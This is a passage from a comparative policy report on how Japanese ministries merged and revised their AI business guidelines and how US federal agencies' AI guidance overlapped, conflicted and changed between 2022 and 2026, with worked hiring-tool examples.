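The two ministries divided the subject differently. MIC had one text on developing AI and another on using it, while METI had a single text on how companies should manage AI at every stage. The three texts duplicated each other more than they conflicted. A firm that trained a hiring tool, sold it and also used it to recruit its own staff would have needed all three, each of which covered privacy and transparency.

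### How two ministries wrote one text

In May 2023 the AI Strategy Council, a panel of experts advising the government, concluded that the spread of generative AI made it necessary to consider revising the existing guidelines. In response, MIC and METI decided to merge the guidelines as well as revise them. MIC's *Result of Solicitation for Opinions on the "(Draft) AI Guidelines for Business"* (2024) gives the aim as "unified and easy-to-understand guidelines" for a wide range of businesses.

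According to the official outline, 総務省・経済産業省's *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.0版）概要* (2024), the ministries acted as joint secretariat, but each kept its own panel of experts with a working group under it. The consultancy Boston Consulting Group ran METI's panel and working group, and covers this work in its report to the ministry, *令和5年度 デジタル取引環境整備事業* (2024).

A draft was ready in December 2023, and the public could comment on it from 20 January to 19 February 2024. According to METI's *AI Guidelines for Business Ver 1.0 Compiled* (2024), the two panels met jointly on 14 March to settle the text, and the ministries took it to the AI Strategy Council and published it on 19 April, eleven months after the process began.

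The ministries received 3,947 comments, 3,506 from individuals and the rest from 47 organisations. The ministries' published reply names the organisations, which include the business federation Keidanren, Microsoft's Japanese company and Google, as well as publishers, record companies and an animation group with an interest in copyright. The ministries nonetheless left copyright to the agencies already in charge of it, which made it easier for the two ministries to agree but left the merged guidelines less complete.

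They also kept the text non-binding. The current version, MIC and METI's *AI Guidelines for Business* (2026), gives three reasons: law changes more slowly than AI does, detailed obligations might hold back innovation, and Japan hopes AI will help with a shrinking workforce.

### What they kept and what they left out

The main change for readers was a division by role. A developer builds AI models and systems. A provider puts them into a product or service, and a business user uses that product in its own work. Everyone reads the common part, which has ten principles, and then the part for their own role. An appendix gives practical examples and a checklist.

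A Japanese company that made a hiring tool would be a developer and, if it also ran the service, a provider. The employer would be a business user, and the ministries ask business users to try to prevent unexpected disadvantages to people affected by the tool. South Korea's act places no duties on users, so Japan asks more of the employer, but only as advice that a rejected applicant could not enforce.

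The joint text is based on the three values in the Cabinet Office's Social Principles (dignity, diversity and inclusion, and sustainability). The ministries reworked the principles beneath those values, drawing on the OECD's principles. The text also includes a section on how to build AI governance in a company, which was the subject of METI's old guidelines. MIC and METI tell businesses to consult the joint text "instead of the existing guidelines", a clear sign of convergence. South Korea's national principles of 2026 contain no such instruction.

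The ministries did not address the merged guidelines to people who use AI outside work or are merely affected by it, or to people and firms that supply data. Businesses should still take both groups into account. In May 2024, one month after the merger, the Consumer Affairs Agency published a handbook on generative AI for consumers.

### Keeping a joint text up to date

The ministries call the guidelines a living document. They published two smaller revisions, version 1.01 in November 2024 and version 1.1 in March 2025 (Anderson Mori & Tomotsune, 2025), before releasing version 1.2 on 31 March 2026. Nagano (2025), a METI official, said in *AIガバナンス関連施策の最新動向* that the ministries usually update the guidelines once or twice a year, with no fixed schedule.

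For version 1.2, the ministries collected comments from their panels, surveyed businesses and drew up a list of issues, which they divided between them. According to their *AI事業者ガイドラインの令和7年度更新内容* (2026), MIC's panel handled new technology and the description of risks, METI's handled the three roles and the definitions of words such as "training", and both worked on making the text easier to use. The consultancy PwC served both ministries, according to MIC's *令和7年度の活動について* (2026).

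Most of the new material concerned AI agents, which act on their own towards a goal, and "physical AI", such as robots. The ministries also settled some awkward cases. For example, a firm that further trains somebody else's model and sells the result is both a developer and a provider. Discriminatory output, previously classed as a technical risk, is now treated as an ethical and legal one, because nobody can tell from the technology alone whether a result is discriminatory. This affects who in a company should review a hiring tool. An engineer can measure how often it rejects women compared with men, but someone has to judge whether the difference is justified.

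The two ministries even produced separate aids for readers. METI wrote a draft user's guide for businesses new to the subject, and MIC built a chatbot that finds the relevant passages.

The next version is due in March 2027. At a meeting on 30 October 2026, MIC proposed sorting the safeguards for agents and robots, including minimal permissions and a way to stop a misbehaving system, by role, according to the news site 日本時事新聞's *AI事業者ガイドライン、来年3月に更新版* (2026). A separate working group is revising the list of risks. It had met three times by then, and the organisers withheld their explanatory papers each time, according to 日本時事新聞's *AIリスク見直しのWG、3回の会合で分類案へ* (2026). Outsiders can read summaries of the discussions but not the proposals themselves, which fits poorly with the ministries' description of the guidelines as the work of many stakeholders.

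The joint text has lasted through three revisions, but both ministries still publish AI guidance separately. MIC has issued technical guidelines on keeping AI secure, which version 1.2 of the joint text cites. METI has published a guide to civil liability when AI causes harm, which Anderson Mori & Tomotsune described in a June 2026 newsletter.

### What the 2025 law added

Japan passed its AI law in May 2025, and the last parts took effect on 1 September. It is a framework act like South Korea's, but much lighter. According to *日本のAI法制*, by the law firm One Asia Lawyers (2026), it has 28 articles, of which only Article 7 is really addressed to companies, and it contains no penalties. Article 7 asks firms that use AI in their business to try to use it actively, and requires them to cooperate with national and local government measures. The government can also investigate AI providers and give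 them guidance. A company that refused to cooperate would breach a duty but would not be fined under the act.

The law's larger effect was on the government itself. It created an AI Strategic Headquarters, headed by the prime minister and including all the other ministers, and provided for a basic plan for AI policy that the cabinet must approve. The first plan dates from December 2025. According to Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*, the government began revising it about six months later because the technology was moving so fast. The cabinet adopted the second plan on 14 July 2026.

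Article 13 of the law also provides for a national guideline on the proper development and use of AI, which the AI Strategic Headquarters adopted on 19 December 2025 as *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の適正性確保に関する指針*. It lists ten elements, from human-centredness and fairness to AI literacy and innovation. The business guidelines' ten common principles cover the same subjects in a slightly different order. The overlap between the two lists is 100 percent by the Jaccard index, far higher than that between South Korea's national lists of 2020 and 2026.

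So twenty months after the merger, Japan again had two general texts with the same principles. The second has some use because it covers citizens, research bodies and the state as well as business. Ministers also adopted it collectively, so no ministry can easily treat it as another's document. It is more specific in places, too. Under it, for example, those who run AI systems should have a plan for restoring service after a failure, and AI companies with great social influence should look for ways to share their gains with the owners of the data they use.

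The headquarters also said that other guidelines should be consistent with the aims of the national one and easy for businesses and citizens to understand, and that the government should review them as necessary. Companies should draw on those more detailed guidelines when they put the national one into practice. The business guidelines are thus a working manual to be checked against the national guideline. The headquarters did not say who does the checking, whereas in South Korea the science minister can at least issue an opinion.

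Ministries can also pass on the national guideline. In March 2026 the health ministry sent it to the Japan Hospital Association and asked the association to inform its members. The ministry only had to write a covering letter, and hospitals did not have to compare another set of principles.

The light approach may not last. On 27 November 2026 a government panel outlined a bill that would strengthen the state's powers, introduce penalties and require providers of advanced AI to take measures against cyberattacks, according to Jiji Press's *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026). If parliament passes it, some advice in the joint guidelines will cover the same subjects as binding duties, and the ministries will have to explain which parts are binding.

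### What stayed outside the merger

Most of the regulators that enforce statutes stayed out of the merger. The Personal Information Protection Commission, Japan's privacy authority, warned organisations in June 2023 about entering personal data into generative AI services, and it still interprets the privacy law on its own. The Financial Services Agency published a discussion paper on AI in finance in March 2025, and the education ministry has guidelines on generative AI in schools.

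The Agency for Cultural Affairs, which handles copyright, set out its general view of AI and copyright in March 2024, a month before the merger, and added a checklist in July. The Cabinet Office's intellectual property secretariat has also written about the subject. A May 2025 guideline adopted by a council led by the Digital Agency covers the government's own purchases and use of generative AI. Its drafters took the merged business guidelines into account. The defence ministry planned to release its own AI guidelines at the end of November 2026, according to *Japan Defense Ministry to Release AI Guidelines at End-Nov* (2026).

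These bodies do hear what MIC is planning. *ＡＩガバナンス検討会（第29回）議事概要* (2026), the minutes of the MIC panel's February meeting, lists observers from the privacy, competition, financial, consumer, education, copyright, health and defence authorities, among others. Through this loose form of consultation, an observer can warn MIC of a clash before publication, but MIC need not reply publicly, and attendance gives MIC no say over what the observers publish.

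### Training a model on personal and copyrighted data

Suppose a company in Tokyo plans to sell a hiring tool, which it wants to improve by further training a general-purpose language model on thousands of old job applications and on careers articles copied from the web. The company would need to read other documents besides the merged guidelines.

| The company's question | Where to look | Issuer |
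|---|---|---|
| What is our role, and what should we check in the data? | AI Guidelines for Business | MIC and METI |
| Can we reuse the applications? | The privacy law and official guidance on it | Personal Information Protection Commission |
| Can we copy the articles? | The copyright law, the 2024 general view and the checklist | Agency for Cultural Affairs |
| What do we tell authors who ask about the data? | The national guideline and the code on generative AI and intellectual property | AI Strategic Headquarters and Cabinet Office |
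| Who is liable if the tool causes harm? | The guide to civil liability | METI |

MIC and METI tell developers to ensure their data is accurate, be open about it within reason, and take care not to include illegal material such as pirated copies. They then refer the company to the privacy and copyright laws and, in a footnote, to four documents on AI and intellectual property. Two of those documents also include categories for ordinary users and rights holders. The company therefore keeps the role it has under the joint guidelines, but only the other documents cover an author who complains to it.

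Different legal rules also apply to the articles and the job applications. Japanese copyright law lets developers copy works for data analysis in many circumstances, provided that they do not unreasonably harm the owner's interests. That exception does not cover the use of applicants' personal details, which may depend on whether applicants gave them for this purpose. Training one model on both kinds of data could therefore be lawful for the articles but unlawful for the applications.

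The newest document is the Cabinet Office's August 2026 code on intellectual property and transparency in generative AI. It works on a "comply or explain" basis, so a company follows each principle or says publicly why it doesn't. According to *生成AI知財プリンシプル・コード* (2026), slides on the draft by the lawyer Masayuki Watanabe of Miyake law firm, companies should publish an outline of their practices on their websites and be ready to answer enquiries from rights holders and users. If a company can't answer enquiries only because it lacks the staff, it must also say when it will have them. The Cabinet Office is to publish the names of companies that accept the code.

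The code would not apply to a tool that the company trained only on its own data for its own recruiters. If the company sells a specialised tool built on a general-purpose model, it probably counts as a generative AI business. The code also covers foreign firms that offer AI in Japan (The Japan Times, *Government urges AI firms to disclose learning data*, 2026). Amber V (2026), in *Japan adopts new guidelines urging AI companies to disclose training data*, found the Japanese public sceptical because the code has no penalties.

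Three of these texts now deal with openness about training data. MIC and METI ask for it within reason. The headquarters asks companies to respond to disclosure requests as far as possible, and to discuss the matter sincerely even when the data is a trade secret. The Cabinet Office asks companies to publish either an outline of the data or their reason for not doing so. The texts don't conflict, and one careful statement could probably satisfy all three. But no rule deems such a statement compliant with all of them, and a company has to find all three texts first.

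### Whether firms use the merged guidelines

MIC has surveyed businesses about the guidelines twice. In October 2024, six months after the merger, 79 percent of 80 respondents knew of the guidelines and 40 percent had used them in their work, according to MIC's *AI事業者ガイドラインに関する事業者アンケート・ヒアリングの結果 概要* (2025). Only 9 percent had used the checklist or worksheet. A year later, 81 percent of 120 respondents knew of the guidelines and 46 percent had used them, according to MIC's *AI事業者ガイドラインに関する事業者アンケートの結果 概要* (2026).

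These figures are almost certainly too high for Japanese business as a whole. MIC sent the first survey through three associations of AI and IT companies it already had relations with. The second also went to members of the AI Governance Association, who are presumably more interested in the subject than most. The rise in use could also be due to chance. Even if both surveys had used random samples, a rise from 40 percent of 80 respondents to 46 percent of 120 would be consistent with a true change anywhere from a fall of about 8 points to a rise of about 20.

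Respondents' use of the guidelines is more encouraging. They wrote or updated company rules, decided which risks mattered most to them, and trained staff. One firm reviews its internal checklist whenever a new version comes out. These are the firms' own accounts, but they are specific enough to suggest that at least a core group of companies uses the joint text as a reference.

The first survey also asked about the three older documents. Nine of the 80 respondents had used at least one of them but never the new guidelines. They may have used the older documents before 2024, so this does not prove that anyone was still following superseded advice.

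Businesses had many complaints about the merged guidelines. One respondent gave up because the text was so long, and several found it too abstract to apply to a particular case. Some could not tell whether they were providers or users. One supplier worried that customers, perhaps misled by the word "guidelines", were asking it to comply to the letter. The most important complaint about the merger itself was that it had not gone far enough. One respondent pointed out that the Agency for Cultural Affairs still handled copyright and that the Digital Agency had guidelines too, and wanted the state to put everything into one text.

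MIC accepted part of this, conceding that the guidelines mention other agencies' documents one by one, wherever relevant, so readers cannot see at a glance how the documents are related. Version 1.2 defines roles more clearly, and the user's guide and chatbot should help readers cope with its length. The law firm Oh-Ebashi (2026) considers it more usable in practice than earlier versions. But the ministries also added references to more documents. The Cabinet Office plans an online list of relevant guidelines, which would be a simple way to make them easier to find.

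A single text for everything would be longer, which would put off the readers who already give up, and two ministries with a shared timetable would have to wait for a dozen others. It would also have to include the privacy commission, whose advice matters because the commission enforces the law. The merger did remove the repetition between MIC and METI, which was the problem those two could solve. Independent criticism is harder to find than business complaints, partly because scholars who know the guidelines well helped write them. Professors chaired both ministries' panels and the AI Strategy Council.

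### Agreement without a human rights commission

Japan has no national human rights institution. A government bill to create one lapsed in 2012, when the prime minister dissolved the lower house. The justice ministry handles human rights complaints, but it is part of the government and was not among the observers at MIC's panel. The Osaka federation of the Buraku Liberation League, which campaigns against discrimination towards descendants of former outcast communities, was one of 47 organisations that commented on the draft guidelines.

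MIC and METI could therefore agree on voluntary guidelines without having to respond to recommendations like those of South Korea's Human Rights Commission. This must have made agreement somewhat easier, because a demand for legislation and official supervision would have been hard to fit into guidelines whose drafters had ruled out detailed obligations from the start.

It was probably not the main reason, however. Only two ministries merged their guidelines, and both wanted to promote AI. Korea's science ministry and communications regulator also had much in common, including a research institute. The Human Rights Commission did not prevent them from writing a joint text, but they had no instruction to write one. In Japan, the AI Strategy Council called for a revision when both ministries' guidelines were out of date.

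The guidelines address human rights despite the lack of a commission. MIC and METI ask businesses to respect at least the rights that the constitution guarantees or that are internationally recognised. The Korean science ministry's assessment guideline is narrower, covering only constitutional rights.

The difference is more likely to appear afterwards. MIC's second survey asked respondents to choose up to five aspects of AI governance they took most seriously. Of the 120 who replied, 67 chose security, the most common answer, while 19 chose human dignity and autonomy and 11 chose bias in AI models. Firms that left out bias may still test for it, but Japan has no independent public body whose job is to question those that don't. A rejected job applicant would have to take the matter to a ministry, a campaign group or a court.

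## AI guidance from United States federal agencies

Most federal AI guidance explains how an agency interprets laws older than the technology. Congress has passed no framework act on AI like South Korea's, and American agencies have not merged their guidance as two Japanese ministries did. The president can redirect many agencies at once and has done so since January 2025, so much of their 2024 guidance to firms is gone, although most of the laws it explained are still in force.

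### Who writes federal AI guidance

The most general document is the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a science agency that does not regulate how companies use AI. Congress told NIST to write the framework, and NIST published it in January 2023. It divides risk management into four functions: "govern" (assign responsibility), "map" (work out what a system is for and whom it could affect), "measure" (test it) and "manage" (deal with the risks). Any organisation may use the framework, but no general law requires companies to.

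The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president, published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in October 2022. It created no legal rights but set out five principles: safe and effective systems, protection against algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and human alternatives to automated systems.

Memoranda from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office, are stricter because federal agencies have to comply with them. They tell agencies how to use and buy AI, which affects companies through contracts. Under OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), agencies had until 11 March 2026 to make sure that their contracts for large language models required suppliers to follow principles on truthfulness and ideological neutrality. Firms that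 never sell to the government can ignore this requirement. An older OMB memorandum, from 2020, instead advises agencies to avoid needless burdens when they regulate private companies' AI.

How regulators interpret existing law usually matters most to private firms. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) has issued guidance on AI in lending, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) on AI in hiring, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) on misleading claims about AI products. The Food and Drug Administration advises medical device makers on how to get advance approval for future changes to an AI model.

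A regulator can also interpret a law through a formal ruling with legal force. In early 2024, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) confirmed that an existing law on robocalls covers cloned voices. Shortly before, automated calls imitating President Biden had urged New Hampshire voters to stay away from the primary (Fortune, 2024).

### The Blueprint and the NIST framework

On 19 January 2023, a week before NIST finished its framework, Frank Lucas and James Comer, the Republican chairs of the House science and oversight committees, wrote to OSTP's director, Arati Prabhakar. They complained that the Blueprint was sending "conflicting messages about U.S. federal AI policy", FedScoop reported. Their staff had already raised the matter on a call with OSTP in December, according to Akin Gump's *House GOP Leaders Voice Concerns about Conflicting Guidance on AI* (2023). The chairs wanted written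 answers to 17 questions, including whether OSTP had coordinated with NIST. Inside Cybersecurity's *House GOP committee leaders press White House on potential policy conflicts* gives the deadline as twelve days.

MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Seek Answers on OSTP's AI Bill of Rights* reports that the chairs singled out two "fundamental issues," the definition of AI and the principles that make it trustworthy.

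NIST defines an AI system as an engineered or machine-based system that, for a given set of objectives, produces outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence its surroundings. OSTP's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights instead uses the term "automated systems", which includes almost any software or process that uses computation to determine outcomes or help people make decisions. However, the Blueprint applies only to systems that could meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities or access to important services.

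An employer might use a spreadsheet that awards points for experience and qualifications and rejects everyone who scores below 60. The Blueprint clearly covers this spreadsheet because it helps decide who gets a job. Few engineers would call it AI, although NIST's definition might be broad enough to include it. A program that recommends chess moves fits NIST's definition but is too trivial for the Blueprint to cover. An employer that checked its software against each document would end up with two different lists of covered software.

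The principles differ less. NIST lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI: valid and reliable, safe, secure and resilient, accountable and transparent, explainable and interpretable, privacy-enhanced, and fair. If safety, fairness, privacy and explanation count as shared, the NIST and OSTP lists share four of eight distinct items, a Jaccard index of 50 percent. That is in the middle of the range for South Korea's lists. OSTP's fifth principle, that people should be able to opt out of an automated system and deal with a human where appropriate, has no equivalent in NIST's list and is the difference that would cost a firm most.

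A firm could still follow both documents by adopting the wider definition and keeping a person available, so this was the milder kind of inconsistency. The chairs' argument about procedure was stronger. Congress had asked for NIST's framework, and NIST had been working on it in public since July 2021. The White House released its own list about three months before NIST was due to finish.

Prabhakar replied that both documents had "critical roles" and showed how closely the White House and NIST were working together, according to FedScoop. As an example of their agreement, she said both would protect intellectual property when outsiders evaluate an AI system, which is a fairly minor point. NIST also published a table matching its characteristics to the Blueprint's principles. The table helped readers compare the principles but did not change either definition.

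### The joint statement of April 2023

Three months after the chairs' letter, the heads of four enforcement agencies (the CFPB, the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division, the EEOC and the FTC) issued a statement that used OSTP's wider term, "automated systems". In *Joint Statement on Enforcement Efforts Against Discrimination and Bias in Automated Systems*, Chopra, Clarke and colleagues defined these as software and algorithmic processes, including AI, that automate work or help people make decisions. They said existing law applies to these systems as it does to any other practice.

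The agencies mostly cited as evidence work that each had already done alone. The CFPB had told lenders that a model's complexity did not excuse them from explaining why they refused an applicant. The Justice Department had argued in court that the Fair Housing Act covers algorithms that screen tenants. The EEOC had explained how disability law applies to hiring software. The FTC had warned firms against unsupported claims about AI and had made some firms destroy algorithms trained on data they should not have collected.

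The agencies also said that discrimination can arise from unrepresentative data, from models too opaque for anyone to check, and from developers who misjudge where customers will use a product. They did not explain how to test for any of these. They stated in a closing note that the document was not technical assistance on how to comply and created no rights or obligations.

A company that already followed the four agencies' guidance therefore had nothing new to do. This made the statement easy to agree on, because no agency had to give up a case or adopt another's method. The statement was weaker than the interagency agreements that Freeman and Rossi describe, which divide up work. For example, the CFPB, the FTC and the Justice Department can all enforce the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and the statement does not specify which of them would act against a particular lender.

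The statement had some value as a warning. An executive who thought that existing law did not cover AI could learn otherwise from two and a half pages, without reading four agencies' publications. Five more federal departments joined the pledge in April 2024. But nothing in the statement bound the signatories' successors, and all four original signatories had left their posts by early February 2025.

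### Two commissions and political advertising

In 2024 the FCC and the Federal Election Commission (FEC) argued publicly over which of them should deal with AI in campaign advertisements. The FEC had been considering the subject since July 2023, when the advocacy group Public Citizen petitioned it to clarify that the law against fraudulent misrepresentation covers deliberately deceptive AI content. The petition drew more than 2,000 comments.

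On 22 May 2024 the FCC's chairwoman, Jessica Rosenworcel, announced a different plan, which would require broadcasters to tell audiences when a political advertisement contained AI-generated content and to note it in their public files. The FCC stressed that it was not proposing to ban anything. The table compares the two plans, using the version of the FCC's proposal in the Federal Register (2024).

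| | FCC proposal | Petition to the FEC |
|---|---|---|
| Main effect | A label on advertisements with AI-generated content | Confirmation that an existing ban on fraud covers deceptive AI content |
| Who would have to comply | Broadcasters, and cable and satellite companies that air their own programming | Federal candidates and their agents |
| Whose advertisements | Federal and state candidates, and groups campaigning on issues | Federal candidates |
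| Harmless AI content | Needs a label | Unaffected |
| Streaming and social media | Outside the FCC's reach | Covered |

In a letter of 3 June, written before he had seen the text, FEC chairman Sean Cooksey (2024) objected that Congress had given the FEC sole authority over disclaimers on political communications, and warned of "irreconcilable conflicts" that might end in court. His main precedent was a 1988 appeals court decision that stopped the Postal Service from adding its own disclaimer rules for political mail. He also feared that new rules a few weeks before the election would confuse campaigns and make broadcasters reluctant to carry their advertisements.

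Three days later, the FEC's vice chair took almost the opposite view, telling the FCC that no single agency had the jurisdiction or capacity to deal with every aspect of the problem and that the two commissions' rules could complement each other (Weintraub, 2024). An FCC spokesperson said the FEC planned to act in the same election year, and asked why only one commission's new rules would sow chaos (Communications Daily, 2024).

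In July, the FCC voted three to two, on party lines, to adopt the proposal for public comment (Inside Global Tech, *FCC Proposes Labeling and Disclosure Rules for AI-Generated Content in Political Ads*, 2024). Carr (2024) made the fullest case against it in *Statement of Commissioner Brendan Carr, Dissenting*. He argued that because the FCC could regulate television and radio but not streaming, the same advertisement would carry a label on television but not on a streaming service, where viewers might take the missing label as proof that the pictures were real. He also argued that the proposal defined AI-generated content so broadly that almost any modern advertisement would qualify, so lawyers would advise their clients to label everything and the labels would become uninformative.

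Both of these points seem right, but the claim of an irreconcilable conflict is much weaker. A campaign could label its AI content for the FCC and avoid fraud for the FEC without either duty interfering with the other. The 1988 precedent also fits the FCC less well than it fits the Postal Service, because Congress has given the FCC some duties over political advertising, as Carr acknowledged. These include making stations identify sponsors and keep records.

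Carr came closer to identifying a strict conflict when he argued from the FCC's own statute, which bars broadcasters from censoring a candidate's advertisement. If a candidate refused to say whether an advertisement used AI, a station that did not know might have to choose between airing it without the label and illegally rejecting it. A station that knew about the AI could add the label itself. This problem would have existed even without the FEC.

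Corn-Revere, Terr and Coleman (2024), who work for the free speech group FIRE, accused the FCC of preparing for a "regulatory land rush". Their accusation fits the theory that agencies publish early to claim jurisdiction, but the timing is also consistent with alarm over the New Hampshire calls.

The FEC decided its part of the matter on 19 September 2024. Members voted three to one, with two abstentions, against writing a new rule, and then five to one for a non-binding interpretation, according to AAPC's *FEC Issues No New Rulemaking in the use of AI*. FEC's *Commission approves Notification of Disposition, Interpretive Rule on artificial intelligence* (2024) explains that the law is "technology neutral", so it covers fraud committed with AI just as it covers fraud committed with a forged signature. The Regulatory Review's *Artificial Intelligence in Political Campaigns* (2024) points out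 that this leaves open whether a deepfake of a candidate is fraudulent misrepresentation. The statute is also narrow. It bans candidates and their agents from damaging a rival by pretending to speak for that rival, and bans anyone from raising money under a false identity. An independent group that makes a deepfake and asks for no money may fall outside both bans.

The FCC never finished its rule. By October 2024, Carr no longer expected one before the election (Neenan, 2024, *AI in Political Ads Rule Unlikely Before Election*), and he became the commission's chairman the following January. Broadcast Law Blog's *Deep Fakes in Political Ads* concludes that the two agencies' efforts led to no national rules. More than 30 states have passed their own, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026).

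Although two agencies had claimed the subject, neither gave voters a label. This looks like the neglect that Buzbee predicted, but the cause was different. The commissions divided along party lines over whether anyone should do the work, rather than each waiting for the other to pay for it, and no one outside could settle the question for them.

By the 2026 midterm elections, both the FCC and the FEC had moved further away from policing AI. ABC News' *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026) reports that the FCC was weighing a conservative group's request to let political callers use artificial voices, including AI-generated ones, without the recipient's consent. CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day, the nation's campaign finance regulator* (2026) reports that the FEC was down to two of its six members and could not enforce campaign law.

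### How a president changes every agency's guidance

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI gave dozens of agencies tasks and deadlines. NIST was to add a companion document on generative AI to its existing framework, the Labor Department was to advise federal contractors on hiring with AI, and OMB was to set rules for the government's own systems. The order took its definition of AI from a 2021 statute, and that definition is worded much like NIST's. Biden mostly "encouraged" independent regulators such as the FCC and the FTC to act, because presidents had traditionally not given them orders.

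President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, but this did not cancel what agencies had already published under it. Three days later he signed a second order requiring agencies to review that work and suspend, revise or rescind anything that conflicted with the new policy of promoting American leadership in AI. Each agency therefore made its own decisions, some within days and others over many months.

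OMB replaced Biden's two memoranda on AI in April 2025. The new versions kept much of the old system, although the White House (2025) presented them as a way to "remove unnecessary bureaucratic restrictions". Agencies still had to appoint chief AI officers, now within 60 days, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *White House mandates AI leadership at federal agencies*. OMB merged Biden's separate categories for AI that affects rights and AI that affects safety into one, "high-impact AI". Agencies must still test such systems, assess their impact, keep humans in charge and give people a way to appeal. OMB mainly dropped specific duties to look for algorithmic discrimination and, where practicable, to let people opt out in favour of a human. The companion memorandum on purchasing gave agencies 270 days to update their procedures, FedManager's *New White House AI Guidance Focuses on American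 Products, Reviewing Risk* reports.

The White House also told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its framework, although the framework is voluntary and Congress had asked for it. At a House hearing in January 2026, Michael Kratsios, who now directs OSTP, defended this by arguing that NIST should concentrate on the science of measurement, according to Roll Call's *White House holds back on national AI framework specifics* (2026).

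Compton (2026) reports in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* that an executive order of 29 September 2026 directs agencies to use "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in official communications. The order gave every agency the same term, which the two House chairs' 17 questions had not done, but it did not give them the same definition. An executive order also cannot change the wording of statutes that refer to artificial intelligence.

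The largest change for overlapping guidance is a February 2025 order that requires independent agencies to send significant regulatory actions to OIRA, the White House office that previously reviewed only executive agencies' rules. The order also bars independent agencies from interpreting the law in ways that contradict the president's or the attorney general's reading. According to Brookings' *The Trump FCC's regulatory guile* (2026), the FCC has gone along with this to the point that its chairman openly acknowledges it is no longer independent.

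Guidance now goes through the same office, at least at the EEOC, which removes some of the freedom that helped guidance multiply. Law360's *EEOC Set To Revoke Guidance On Workers' Criminal History* reports that the commission submitted its plan to withdraw advice on job applicants with criminal records to the White House first. In October 2026, the commission voted to rescind the advice (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*).

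Central review gives the White House a way to settle disputes between agencies, which was missing in 2024. Under the present arrangements, it could probably have told the FCC and the FEC which of them should handle political deepfakes. But these arrangements also mean that agencies' mistakes are no longer independent. In April 2025, Trump ordered all agencies to give low priority to enforcing the law on disparate impact, which covers practices that disadvantage one group without any intent to discriminate. Hiring and lending models are most likely to discriminate in this way, so several agencies may miss the same hazard at once.

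### What survives, and what the law still requires

An agency can withdraw its own guidance at any time, but only Congress can repeal the statute that the guidance explains.

The clearest example is the CFPB, which withdrew 67 guidance documents in one notice on 12 May 2025. The list in PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review* includes the 2022 circular on complex algorithms that the bureau's director had cited in the joint statement. WBK's *Federal Regulatory Developments* lists several withdrawn documents on credit refusals that involve AI.

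According to the consumer law centre NCLC, the bureau's notice does not question the content or conclusions of any of the 67 documents, and the bureau withdrew them mainly because of a new policy of generally not issuing guidance. America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* notes that the bureau also described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final".

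If a lender's model rejects a car loan application, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act still entitles the applicant to the specific reasons. A lender that answered "the algorithm decided" would be breaking the law in 2026, as it would have been in 2024. The lender no longer has a guidance document stating this and has less reason to expect a federal regulator to check, but the applicant can still sue.

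Firms can also wrongly assume that all the old guidance has been withdrawn. Morgan Lewis' *CFPB revokes guidance in sweeping rollback of agency policies and priorities* (2025) found at least 33 guidance documents that the CFPB had not withdrawn. The table shows the status of the main federal documents on AI.

| Document | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, 2023 | In use and voluntary, with White House instructions to remove some subjects |
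| OSTP's Blueprint, 2022 | In the archive of Biden's White House website only |
| Joint statement of four agencies, 2023 | Never binding, and its signatories have left |
| OMB memorandum on regulating private AI, 2020 | Survived the change of president; GAO lists it alongside orders from July 2025 |
| OMB memoranda on agencies' own AI, 2024 | Replaced in April 2025 |
| OMB memorandum on unbiased AI, 2025 | In force until December 2027, unless OMB decides otherwise |
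| CFPB circulars on AI and credit refusals | Withdrawn in May 2025; the duty to give reasons remains |
| EEOC guides to AI in hiring, 2022 and 2023 | Off the EEOC's website since January 2025; the statutes remain |
| FEC interpretation on AI and fraud, 2024 | Stands, though the FEC had too few members in October 2026 to enforce it |
| FCC ruling on cloned voices in robocalls, 2024 | The FCC took comments in October 2026 on a waiver for political calls |

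Most documents about the government's own use of AI have been replaced, while most of those that explained civil rights and consumer law to companies have disappeared. Any new administration needs some rules for its own agencies, but it doesn't have to explain statutes to companies such as lenders.

### An automated hiring decision in 2024 and 2026

Suppose the Seoul company sells its hiring tool to an Ohio warehouse operator that also does some work for the federal government. The tool recommends 60 of the 100 men who apply and 42 of the 100 women.

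In 2024 the warehouse could check these figures against a 2023 EEOC guide, which applied the commission's "four-fifths" rule of thumb to software. Under that rule, a ratio below 80 percent is a warning sign, and the women's rate divided by the men's is 42 ÷ 60, or 70 percent. The warehouse would then have to show that the tool measures something the job requires. It could not simply blame our company, because in the EEOC's view an employer may be responsible for a tool that someone else designed.

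| Agency | Its position in 2024 | What the warehouse faces now |
|---|---|---|
| EEOC | Civil rights and disability law cover hiring software, with guides on how to check it | The same statutes, without the guides and with little federal interest in unintended discrimination |
| Labor Department | Federal contractors should keep records on AI hiring tools and monitor them for bias | No general duty on race and sex, because Trump revoked the 1965 order behind it; separate statutes on disability and veterans remain |
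| FTC | Using a tool with discriminatory effects, or selling one on unsupported claims, may break the FTC Act | The same act |
| NIST | Voluntary advice on managing bias, among other risks | Voluntary advice, with less support from the White House for work on bias |
| OSTP | Tell applicants about the tool and offer a human alternative where appropriate | Nothing |

If a federal agency used the tool on its own applicants, OMB's memorandum would also apply, and the agency would probably have to treat the tool as high-impact AI.

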